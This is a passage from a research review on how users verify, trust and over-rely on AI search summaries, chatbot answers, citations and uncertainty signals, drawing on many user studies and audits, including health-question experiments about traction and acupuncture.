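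The second figure probably understates what users saw, because the saved conversations don't always include the source panels that appear on screen. For example, web addresses appear in only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search tool known for citing its sources. The figures are better evidence that phrases like "research suggests" are common than that links are rare. A user who reads such a phrase without a link may think someone has already checked the claim, but has no easy way to check it herself.

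Biswas and Lin used an AI model to sort the users' replies into three groups. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" Challenging meant saying the answer was wrong or proposing a different one. Accepting meant carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time and accepted it the rest of the time. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

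These rates don't measure how often people verify answers. The logs omit link clicks and outside browsing, so a user who spent ten minutes on a medical website and then carried on chatting would count as accepting the answer. They also leave out anyone who read the answer and never replied. The rates may also overstate checking, because asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check when the reply comes from the same system. It can amount to verification if the chatbot then finds a source that the user reads.

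The wording of an answer was a poor guide to what the user would do next. Users checked slightly more often when an answer expressed uncertainty. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted users' behavior better than 11 features of the answer did, but neither set predicted it well. Among longer conversations, the group with the most checking and challenging made up 14.0% of those seeking technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those seeking help with writing. One possible reason is that technical errors are often easy to notice. A user who runs faulty code sees it fail, whereas the woman with back pain could finish a course of treatment without learning whether the answer was right.

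Checking and challenging also clustered in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. After checking one answer, a user checked the next one 21.9% of the time, compared with 8.2% after accepting one. Most of that gap came from differences between whole conversations rather than from one check leading to another. This resembles the split between people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but the analysis tracked conversations rather than individuals. A cluster might therefore reflect a skeptical person, a difficult topic or a run of bad answers. Differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so more of it may depend on the particular question and answer.

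### Less effort and more confidence with chat

People may check chatbot answers less than they compare search results without making more mistakes. *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of the two, tracked 1,526 people in the United States as they did practical search tasks with either ChatGPT or Google. Those with ChatGPT relied less on primary web sources, but they were faster and more likely to find the correct solution. Participants nevertheless said they preferred Google.

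A 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, as summarized by Yazan and colleagues, was less favorable to chat but also found that it saved effort. People used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. With chat they were more satisfied, made fewer clicks, spent less time and felt more successful, but they did equally well with both. Saving effort without losing accuracy is a benefit, so not every skipped check should count as overreliance. It is more worrying that people felt more successful with chat when they weren't, because people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check it.

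Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, saw the same mismatch in more detail. They gave 22 people a web search engine and a chatbot side by side and asked them four yes-or-no health questions, including one about traction, a treatment that stretches the spine. Participants answered each question before and after using the tools and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from medical studies.

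| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

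Participants' confidence rose on all four questions, and it rose most on the two where accuracy fell. By the end, they were about as sure of their mostly wrong answers about traction as of their mostly right ones about melatonin. The correct answer to both questions where accuracy fell was "no", and Chinese AI summaries also got questions of that kind wrong more often.

The chatbot doesn't account for all the errors. Only one of the 22 participants relied on it alone for the traction question, while 73% used both the chatbot and web search. Across the four questions, people were right 77% of the time with web search alone, 76% with chat alone and 47% with both. The last figure is lower at least partly because people tended to use both tools on the questions they knew least about.

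The tools differed more clearly in how much people checked the information they got. On the 17 occasions when someone used only the chatbot, Mayerhofer and colleagues recorded one attempt to verify the answer. That participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and got the correct answer. On the 26 occasions when someone used only web search, they considered where the information came from 16 times. One participant remarked that the chatbot gave no source and that there was no way to tell if it was right, then said they would trust it completely. Others went from the chatbot to the search engine to check what it had told them. As in the larger experiment, individuals differed a good deal. Some tried to verify something in every task, and five people never did.

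People chose which tool to use, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two. Those who used only the chatbot were more confident beforehand than those who used both, and might have checked little anyway. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, and provided no links. Current assistants make fewer mistakes and usually cite sources, so accuracy and the amount of checking could both be different today.

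### When searching makes things worse

Participants in that study did worse on two questions after searching. Larger experiments on false news found a similar effect before AI answers were common. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication, and compared their ratings with the verdicts of six professional fact-checkers. In four experiments, encouraging people to search online made them 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points.

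Checking can make people's judgments less accurate. In one of the experiments, 1,010 people judged a false or misleading article, searched online and then judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false or misleading switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it corrected their judgment.

Aslett and colleagues' main explanation is that search engines sometimes have little reliable material to offer. Publishers of false stories copy from one another and repeat distinctive phrases, so anyone who searches for those phrases finds more false stories. Fact-checks often appear late or not at all. In a fifth experiment, which recorded the search results people saw, the harmful effect was concentrated among those who got lower-quality results. The effect was about as large when new participants judged the same articles three to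 six months later.

Popular false news is an extreme case, because someone usually wrote it to mislead and other sites benefit from repeating it. Most questions people ask an assistant have better sources. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so it didn't always mislead people.

The experiments suggest that a search is likely to expose an AI tool's error when the model has misread a good page or relied on an old snippet. The page itself will usually show the mistake, as Walters and colleagues found with outdated answers. But if the model has accurately summarized a bad page, opening the link will seem to confirm the error. The woman with back pain would need to find a source with different evidence, which she may not get from ten clinics that all sell acupuncture.

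## AI summaries and assistants on the search results page

If the woman with back pain asks Google her question, the pages that could correct a wrong answer are on her screen, just below the AI summary. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* reports that 60% of US adults in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. She is especially likely to see a summary because she phrased her search as a question. WashU (2026), the university's account of the audit by Xu and colleagues, reports that nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches.

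Where a summary appears on the results page affects what users read first, and a more complete summary may leave them no reason to read on. When the summary is at the top, users don't have to compare the links themselves. If it also gives a clear yes or no, they may feel that their search is over.

Google recently began giving website owners separate click figures for its AI features, and these suggest that people click less often when a summary can give them the full answer. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Lily Ray reports on the figures for more than 30 sites. Click rates were highest for pages where people have to do something, such as log in, enter a giveaway or use a free tool, and lowest for definitions, quotations and single facts. These are informal observations rather than a controlled study.

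An AI summary may influence people more because it appears first, even when they go on to read the search results. In *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 483 people listened to an AI-generated podcast and read a page of search results on a debated topic, such as whether obesity is a disease. Those who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who saw the search results first. Podcasts differ from search summaries, but both present a single finished account.

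### Fewer clicks when a summary appears

Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and published its findings on clicks in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same data more fully. People clicked on a search result about half as often when the page had an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits.

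The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for individual habits. But Google decides which searches get an overview, and those searches may differ in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, weeks after people had seen them, so they probably put some searches in the wrong group.

A randomized experiment avoids these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used AI Mode, Google's chat version of search. The extension recorded when an overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare similar searches with and without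 one.

| Measure | Without an overview | With an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits with a click on a search result | 15% | 8% |
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits that ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to other websites per search | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no click to another website | 54% | 72% |

More than half of these searches would have ended without a click anyway, and the overviews added about 18 more per 100 searches. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that people with overviews, who visited fewer pages, spent about as long on each one as people without overviews.

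The drop in clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. For those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times per search with the overview and 0.60 times without it. When the overview was lower down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. This suggests that moving a summary below the first few links would restore most of the lost clicks, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because Google chose the positions and may put overviews lower on searches where people would click regardless. A fair test would randomly vary where the same summary appears.

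Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University ran a second experiment, with 1,100 people over seven days. Hiding AI overviews again increased clicks to websites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*. Google changed its page code partway through, so the extension hid only about half of the overviews, and the full effect is probably larger than measured.

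The reports of these experiments give clicks and satisfaction rather than whether people were right, so they can't separate overreliance from time well saved.

### A wrong summary above the links

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Can You Tell Me?* by showing people a deliberately incorrect summary. They gave each of 261 participants one of Mayerhofer and colleagues' questions about antioxidants, melatonin and traction. Participants could search freely and open any result before answering yes or no.

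The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three pages. The first had only links. The second added an AI summary, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the search snippets. The researchers' instructions made the model give the wrong answer when someone searched for a direct answer to the health question. The third page had the same summary plus a chat assistant that taught people how to evaluate information.

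| | Links only | Rigged summary | Rigged summary and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong summary reduced the share of correct answers by almost 23 percentage points, although participants could have ignored it and used the links underneath. Those who saw it were about as confident as those who didn't, so they couldn't tell from their confidence that something had gone wrong.

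People who opened at least one result answered correctly 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. Only about 4 points of this 22-point gap come from differences between the three pages: people opened results most often on the links-only page, which had no false summary to mislead them. Reading the results may explain the rest, or careful people may both read more and answer better.

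The links also had problems. Across the three pages, 89.4% of participants were right about melatonin, where the correct answer is yes, but only 41.7% were right about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction, where it is no. Bink and colleagues used an AI model to label the search snippets and found that those giving only a "yes" were about twice as common as those giving only a "no". Clicks were far more lopsided, with "yes" snippets on 56.0% of the first results people opened after each search and "no" snippets on 1.8%. Someone who hopes traction works can therefore read several pages about it without opening one that says it doesn't.

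### An assistant that taught people to check

The assistant on the third page was meant to counter the false summary without giving the answer itself. Its main technique was lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it. It also used SIFT, a four-step routine:

1. Stop before accepting or sharing a claim.
2. Investigate the source.
3. Find better coverage.
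4. Trace the claim to its original context.

For the woman with back pain, this might mean noticing that she is about to accept the summary, looking up who runs the website it cites, searching for a medical review of traction, and finding the study behind a phrase like "research shows". The assistant asked questions to lead people through this kind of reasoning. It couldn't see their searches, clicks or search results, so they had to describe them.

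Of the 92 participants who had the assistant, 89 wrote to it, and in 92% of cases they did so before searching. They spent an average of about three minutes talking with it, in a study that the researchers had expected to take seven minutes in total. Many people spent the time discussing how to evaluate sources rather than looking at any.

Both groups with the rigged summary saw the same kind of page, except that one also had the assistant. The share who opened a result was 64.2% without the assistant and 42.4% with it, so the assistant is the likely reason for the drop. Bink and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of results people viewed, with averages of 2.00 with links only, 1.88 with the summary and 1.62 with the summary and assistant, but these averages exclude everyone who viewed none. Across all participants, the averages are about 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7.

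Many participants asked the assistant the health question directly. They were used to ChatGPT and expected a chat box to answer, and some thought this one was searching in the background. Some ignored its questions and repeated their own, and those who sent only one message typically left when it wouldn't answer. One complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you", which is a reasonable objection from someone who doesn't know which medical sources to trust. Others liked being made to think, and a few said they would use the advice again.

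Bink and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have reduced the harm from the false summary, since accuracy in that group did not differ significantly from accuracy with links only. This doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate. The assistant group was 13.7 percentage points less accurate, a difference (p = 0.043) that would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at the 0.0125 the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Given the group sizes, the raw percentages are compatible with the assistant group doing anywhere from about 28 points worse than the links-only group to about the same.

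The results also don't show that the assistant helped. People who had it were 9 points more accurate than those who saw only the rigged summary, but by the same rough calculation, the true difference could be from 6 points worse to 24 points better. People who exchanged more messages with the assistant tended to be more accurate, but that could also be chance.

A single short session is a hard test for teaching, because learning takes time immediately but might help only in later searches. The experiment didn't follow up with participants. A better assistant might also waste less of their time. With access to the page, it could point to a "no" snippet that the user had skipped instead of asking her how she usually judges a source.

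### Different answers to the same search

When people stop comparing links, the information they get depends more on which system they use and when. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search questions to several systems, including Google's AI Overviews and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with web search. The 100 websites that AI Overviews cited most often had only a 24% overlap with the 100 that GPT-4o mini cited most often. GPT-4o mini cited a median of three sources and took almost nothing from social media, while 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews were to social media and forums. AI Overviews were also shorter, averaging 83 words compared with 140 for GPT-4o mini.

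The list of cited sources didn't fully show what an answer was based on. Huang and colleagues found that the summaries drew more heavily on Wikipedia and long pages than on the other sources they cited, and less on social media and pages with a negative tone. If a skeptical page about traction counts as negative, a summary could lean toward "yes" even when it cites that page.

Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 60% less common in AI Overviews than in answers from GPT-4o mini without web search. Huang and colleagues conclude that the overviews drop cautious language but keep confident language, yet in their data words expressing certainty were also about half as common. The overviews may simply contain less commentary on how certain or uncertain a claim is. They also come from a different model, so the comparison can't show that adding search caused the difference.

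The same system can also give different answers to the same question. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems. They repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" and found that up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes and up to 28% within a day. Since waiting a day made almost no difference, most of the changes probably came from randomness in the systems rather than from new information. A change from "yes" to "neither" is less serious than one from "yes" to "no", but in either case a user who sees only one answer can't tell that it might change.

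The sources behind the answers changed too. When Kirsten and colleagues ran the same searches two months apart, only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared both times, compared with 45% of ordinary search results. On average, 53% of the websites an AI Overview used were not among the top ten ordinary results for that search. WashU reports a lower figure, 29.8%, for the first page of results, based on a later and different set of searches. The links under a summary are therefore partly separate from the ordinary results, which makes them useful for checking the summary.

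### When a summary is worth having

A summary can save effort without replacing the sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had 30 social scientists and students look for publications and data with and without an AI summary of the top five results. The summary described each result and linked to it by number. It didn't try to answer a research question, so people still had a reason to open the results. They opened an average of 3.8 with the summary and 4.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

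Participants found the search less mentally demanding with the summary. Fifteen preferred that version, eight preferred the plain one and seven had no preference. Overall workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence looked slightly better with the summary, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in mental demand was one of six exploratory comparisons, so it may not hold up in a larger study. The researchers checked ten of the summaries, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and judged only five fully correct, though newer models would probably do better.

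In Kaiser and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT did better than Google for everyday search, but the benefits depend on whether the AI is right. Schott and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which an AI search tool saved time but made people less accurate on deliberately difficult questions that the model got wrong.

Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it about the same whether or not they had AI Overviews. More than 95% either noticed no change to Google over the two weeks or weren't sure. This suggests that most people wouldn't miss overviews much, though overviews may still save a few seconds per search without people noticing. Participants liked AI Mode less, rating their search experience about a point lower out of five, even though many of those who disliked it had probably dropped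 out by then.

Bink and colleagues' experiment shows the harm done by a wrong summary, not the effect of summaries in general, because their summary was wrong whenever someone asked the question directly. Their figures still give a rough idea of how good real summaries need to be. Suppose a wrong summary always lowers accuracy by 23 points compared with links alone, and summaries are right nine times in ten. Correct summaries then only have to raise accuracy by about 2.5 points to make up for the harm. Most summaries of simple facts probably meet that standard.

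The test is harder to pass on yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is no. If summaries answer 60% of these correctly, slightly more than the Chinese summaries did, the gain from a correct summary would have to be about 15 points. A gain that large is possible because people also do badly on such questions without a summary, as Mayerhofer and colleagues' participants did on traction. A correct summary could have helped most of them if they trusted it over the pages supporting a yes answer.

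## Citations and links

The woman with back pain sees links after most sentences of the AI's answer. A link can make a sentence look supported even if she never clicks it, and phrases such as "research suggests" can do the same without a link. A link also lets her check the support, but only if it leads to a relevant page and she reads it.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers score an answer's citations in two ways:

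Citation recall = claims that their citations support ÷ all claims

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose the acupuncture answer makes five claims:

| Claim | Links | Content of the linked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Acupuncture is low-risk | 2 | Both support the claim |
| It can ease chronic back pain | 1 | Supports the claim |
| A course takes 12 sessions | 1 | No number of sessions |
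| It works better than painkillers | 1 | A trial that found no difference |
| Many insurers cover it | 0 | None |

Two of the five claims have support, so recall is 40%. Three of the five links support their claim, so precision is 60%. If the company removed the two bad links, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 40%. The woman would waste fewer clicks, but three claims would still lack support. Neither score measures whether a claim is true. The claim about insurers may be correct, and the page that supports the claim about pain may belong to a clinic.

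*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, tested the citations in four early AI search engines. Human judges found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of generated sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

Recent audits of Google's AI Overviews report very different recall. The figures from Xu and colleagues give a recall of 89%. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. If those claims count as unsupported, recall is roughly 40%, excluding statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't fully read. In one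 case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for support only in the citations attached to the statement. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, most only a few words long, while Agnoli and colleagues used realistic health conversations with a median length of 31 words. The 56.7% estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%.

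Newer figures for precision are harder to find. The closest is in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that nearly 40% of the sources listed by four Chinese AI platforms never entered the body of the answer. A user who opens one of those pages may learn nothing about where the answer came from.

A well-cited answer isn't necessarily a good one. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against checklists written by physicians and found no relationship between accuracy and the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the model writes from memory and finds matching pages afterward. However, 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than errors, so the result is weak evidence on whether unsupported statements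 are more often false.

Even a page that supports a claim can be a poor source. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results on the same search page. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited sites were slightly less credible than the ordinary results, with overviews favoring commercial publishers such as WebMD over academic and government sites.

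### The effect of links on trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several interface features on 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Participants read nine answers that Google's AI had written to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. One group saw only the text, and another saw the same text with reference links. Everyone rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral used the average to measure trust. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12.

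Li and Aral found that replacing one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page did not significantly change participants' trust or willingness to share. The answers' other links were unchanged, so participants could easily have missed the bad one. The experiment doesn't show that people would accept an answer in which every link was wrong.

Google's AI answered a search about government policy to fight inflation by mistakenly including measures that fight deflation, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly increased trust in that answer, one of only three out of nine where they clearly did so.

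Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, but not whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment can't show that links cause overreliance. The effect was also small. By comparison, trust was 0.21 points lower when a note under the answer said that few users had found the information helpful than when it said that most had.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. Participants may have noticed the bad citations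 here, but not in Li and Aral's experiment, because every citation in these answers was wrong and hovering over one showed its web address.

Participants checked a citation in this way for only 9.8% of the answers with citations, and they gave those answers lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to people checking what they already distrust. Seeing an unsuitable address could also have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose what to check. An address also reveals little about whether the page supports the answer. Even the relevant citations weren't ChatGPT's sources, since the researchers had found them by searching Google for the finished answer.

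Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, measured whether people accepted answers, but in a pilot with only six participants. When the answer expressed no doubt, participants opened the source 30% of the time and accepted about as many answers with an unrelated source (60%) as with a matching one (63%). Across all answers whose source they opened, they accepted 58% if the source matched and 16% if it didn't, which is consistent with links helping people who use them. But it follows from the published figures that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source and only about 62% of those with a matching one. This is hard to explain, because they couldn't have known which sources matched.

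### Four ways to lay out sources

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) asked 394 people to write a short essay on a disputed policy, such as universal health care, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. It compared four layouts for displaying sources with a version that showed none.

| Layout | Where the source details appear | Times participants pointed at a source card |
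|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 3.8 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the citation number | 5.2 |
| Footer | In a list below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | Next to the sentence that cites the source | 24.0 |

People pointed at source cards far more often when the cards were always visible, although some of this may have been people moving the pointer across a card to reach something else. Most participants never clicked through to a source. They clicked most with the collapsible list (0.85 clicks per person) and least with hover cards (0.32), perhaps because they found all they wanted to know in the preview.

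The layouts had little effect on how credible or satisfying people found the assistant, but they affected how much people said they had learned. When conversations contained few citations, people reported smaller knowledge gains with the footer or sidebar than with no sources. This disadvantage shrank as citations increased, and in He and Liu's statistical model it disappears at roughly 25 per conversation. Conversations in their next experiment, which used a similar task and the same AI model, averaged about 26 citations, so the effect on learning was probably close to zero for a typical participant.

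Interest in the topic was also lower with three of the four layouts, again mainly when there were few citations. Only the sidebar increased people's agreement with the policy they were writing about. He and Liu didn't test whether the new opinions were better informed, so the sidebar may simply have made the assistant more persuasive.

The second experiment, reported in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), compared the same four layouts among 372 people and found no clear effect on trust. People with the collapsible list read sources for an average of 69 seconds, and those with hover cards for 23 seconds. An AI model scored participants' essays for critical thinking. Sidebar users scored lower than collapsible-list users when there were few citations, but higher when there were many. Participants had to cite at least four sources to finish, so they had more reason to look at the sources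 than the woman with back pain does.

### A link for each claim

If all the links are in one list, a user checking a claim has to work out which page supports it. AI Overviews cite a median of eight pages, according to Xu and colleagues. A link next to the claim narrows the search to one or two pages. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM both place citations inside the text and show the sources in a panel beside it.

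He and Liu's second experiment offers some indirect evidence for keeping sources close to the text. After the fourth message, when many sources were in lists further up the conversation, people with the footer used far fewer citations, while citation use kept rising with the other layouts. However, about 60% of participants stopped at the fourth message, so the later figures come from an unusually persistent minority.

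When an AI's answer links to a source for each claim, users still do most of the checking. They have to find the relevant passage on the page and judge whether it supports the claim, and the links don't show which claims most need checking. A sentence may also contain three claims but have a source for only one.

### The supporting passage beside the claim

An interface can show users the relevant passage of a source so they don't have to search for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that the research tool Consensus and Gemini's "Double-check response" feature both show evidence within the interface.

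*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 162 people. Participants judged 15 facts, about 30% of them wrong, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. One group had the full article, another had three passages from it, and a third had an explanation by a second AI. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

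| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Correct judgments if the AI were right 90% of the time | 89% | 84% | 92% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people behaved very differently with each display. Passages saved time and let people catch most errors, while the explanation led them to accept most of the wrong answers. But passages also led to underreliance. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those with passages would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, and the explanation would look best despite the errors it let through. Which display is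 better therefore depends on the stakes.

Passages worked best for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with passages accepted fewer answers than those with the full article, possibly because three paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed. The choice of passages can also mislead users. Irons and colleagues' software picked the paragraphs that shared the most words with the AI's answer, which could favor text resembling a wrong answer over text that corrects it.

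The researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence. Their results therefore describe people who look at passages, and many users of a real product might not look at them.

### A mark on unsupported claims

Marks could show the woman which claims most need checking. InkSync, a writing tool described in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026), highlights text where the AI seems to have added new information, and it prompts the user to verify that information.

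Li and Aral tested a similar feature that marked statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if there was conflicting evidence online. Compared with plain text, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. Trust was another 0.34 points lower when participants saw only the orange marks than when they saw both colors.

Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether they doubted the right claims. They also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text. They may have dismissed the answers instead of investigating them, but this version had no links, so they had no easy way to check.

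Marks on unsupported claims are useful only if the software places them accurately. Agnoli and colleagues compared their automated checker, HallOumi, with human judgments of 100 statements. It flagged 30 of the 33 that people considered unsupported, but also 16 of the 67 that people considered supported. If only 11 in 100 claims were unsupported, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, HallOumi would correctly flag about 10 claims and wrongly flag about 21, so users might soon learn to ignore it. Xu and colleagues used a better checker, which agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts and never flagged a supported claim as contradicted or missing from the sources.

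Even a checker that perfectly detected unsupported statements would mark some that are true. Marking claims that the cited page contradicts might be more useful, since Walters and colleagues found such contradictions mainly in outdated answers.

### Disagreement between sources

A fluent summary can hide disagreement between its sources. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview that gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, although one cited page gave 2023 and another 2024. Sometimes the conflict is within a single page. The Miami Herald reports that an overview about the Bob Marley Museum cited a Wikipedia page that gave the founding year as both 1986 and 1987. An interface could show a note beside the date that sources differ.

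*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* describes "attribution gradients", a prototype interface that splits an answer into claims and sorts the evidence for each. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents a prototype tool for questions about research papers. When the user selects a claim in an answer, the tool grays out the rest of the answer and lists the paper's claims in two groups, those the answer included and relevant ones it omitted. A display like this could show the woman with back pain that a cited review found little benefit from acupuncture, even if the answer never mentioned that finding.

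The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues showed that displays of agreement can make people follow an AI more without good reason. Web pages may agree only because they copy one another or come from the same AI model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the sources behind 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. Of the pages a detector could classify, it labeled about 16% as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), though such detectors make mistakes.

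Showing disagreement can also give weak evidence too much weight. If the interface only counted pages, the woman might see ten clinics in favor of acupuncture and one medical review against it, and conclude the clinics were probably right.

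## Signals of uncertainty

Users could decide what to check more easily if the interface showed how likely each claim was to be right. The signal might be a percentage, a color or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". To be useful, it must be based on a confidence estimate, a number the tool calculates for all or part of an answer.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods into three groups:

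1. **Word probabilities.** A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. If "12" had a probability of only 40% in the sentence "a course takes 12 sessions", the model could easily have written another number.
2. **Asking the model.** The tool prompts the model to state a percentage along with its answer.
3. **Agreement among repeated answers.** The tool puts the same question to the model several times and compares the meaning of the replies. If eight of ten replies say 12 sessions, confidence in that number is 80%.

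Word probabilities take almost no extra work to obtain, but they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model may give similar probabilities to "eases" and "relieves" when either would be correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out. The probabilities behind the AI's choices averaged 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time. Asking the AI how likely each piece was to be the right one reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 44 points to 15.

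Generating several answers to the same question takes more computing, and they can all contain the same mistake. If ten answers all draw on the same acupuncture clinic's page, they may agree on a number of sessions that no medical source supports.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A tool that gives ten answers at 90% confidence is well calibrated if nine are right, but overconfident by 30 percentage points if only six are.

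Ten answers are too few to judge whether a tool's stated confidence is accurate. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives ten answers at 90% confidence, it has a 39% chance of getting exactly nine right and a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. Researchers therefore collect a large number of answers, group them by stated confidence and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error.

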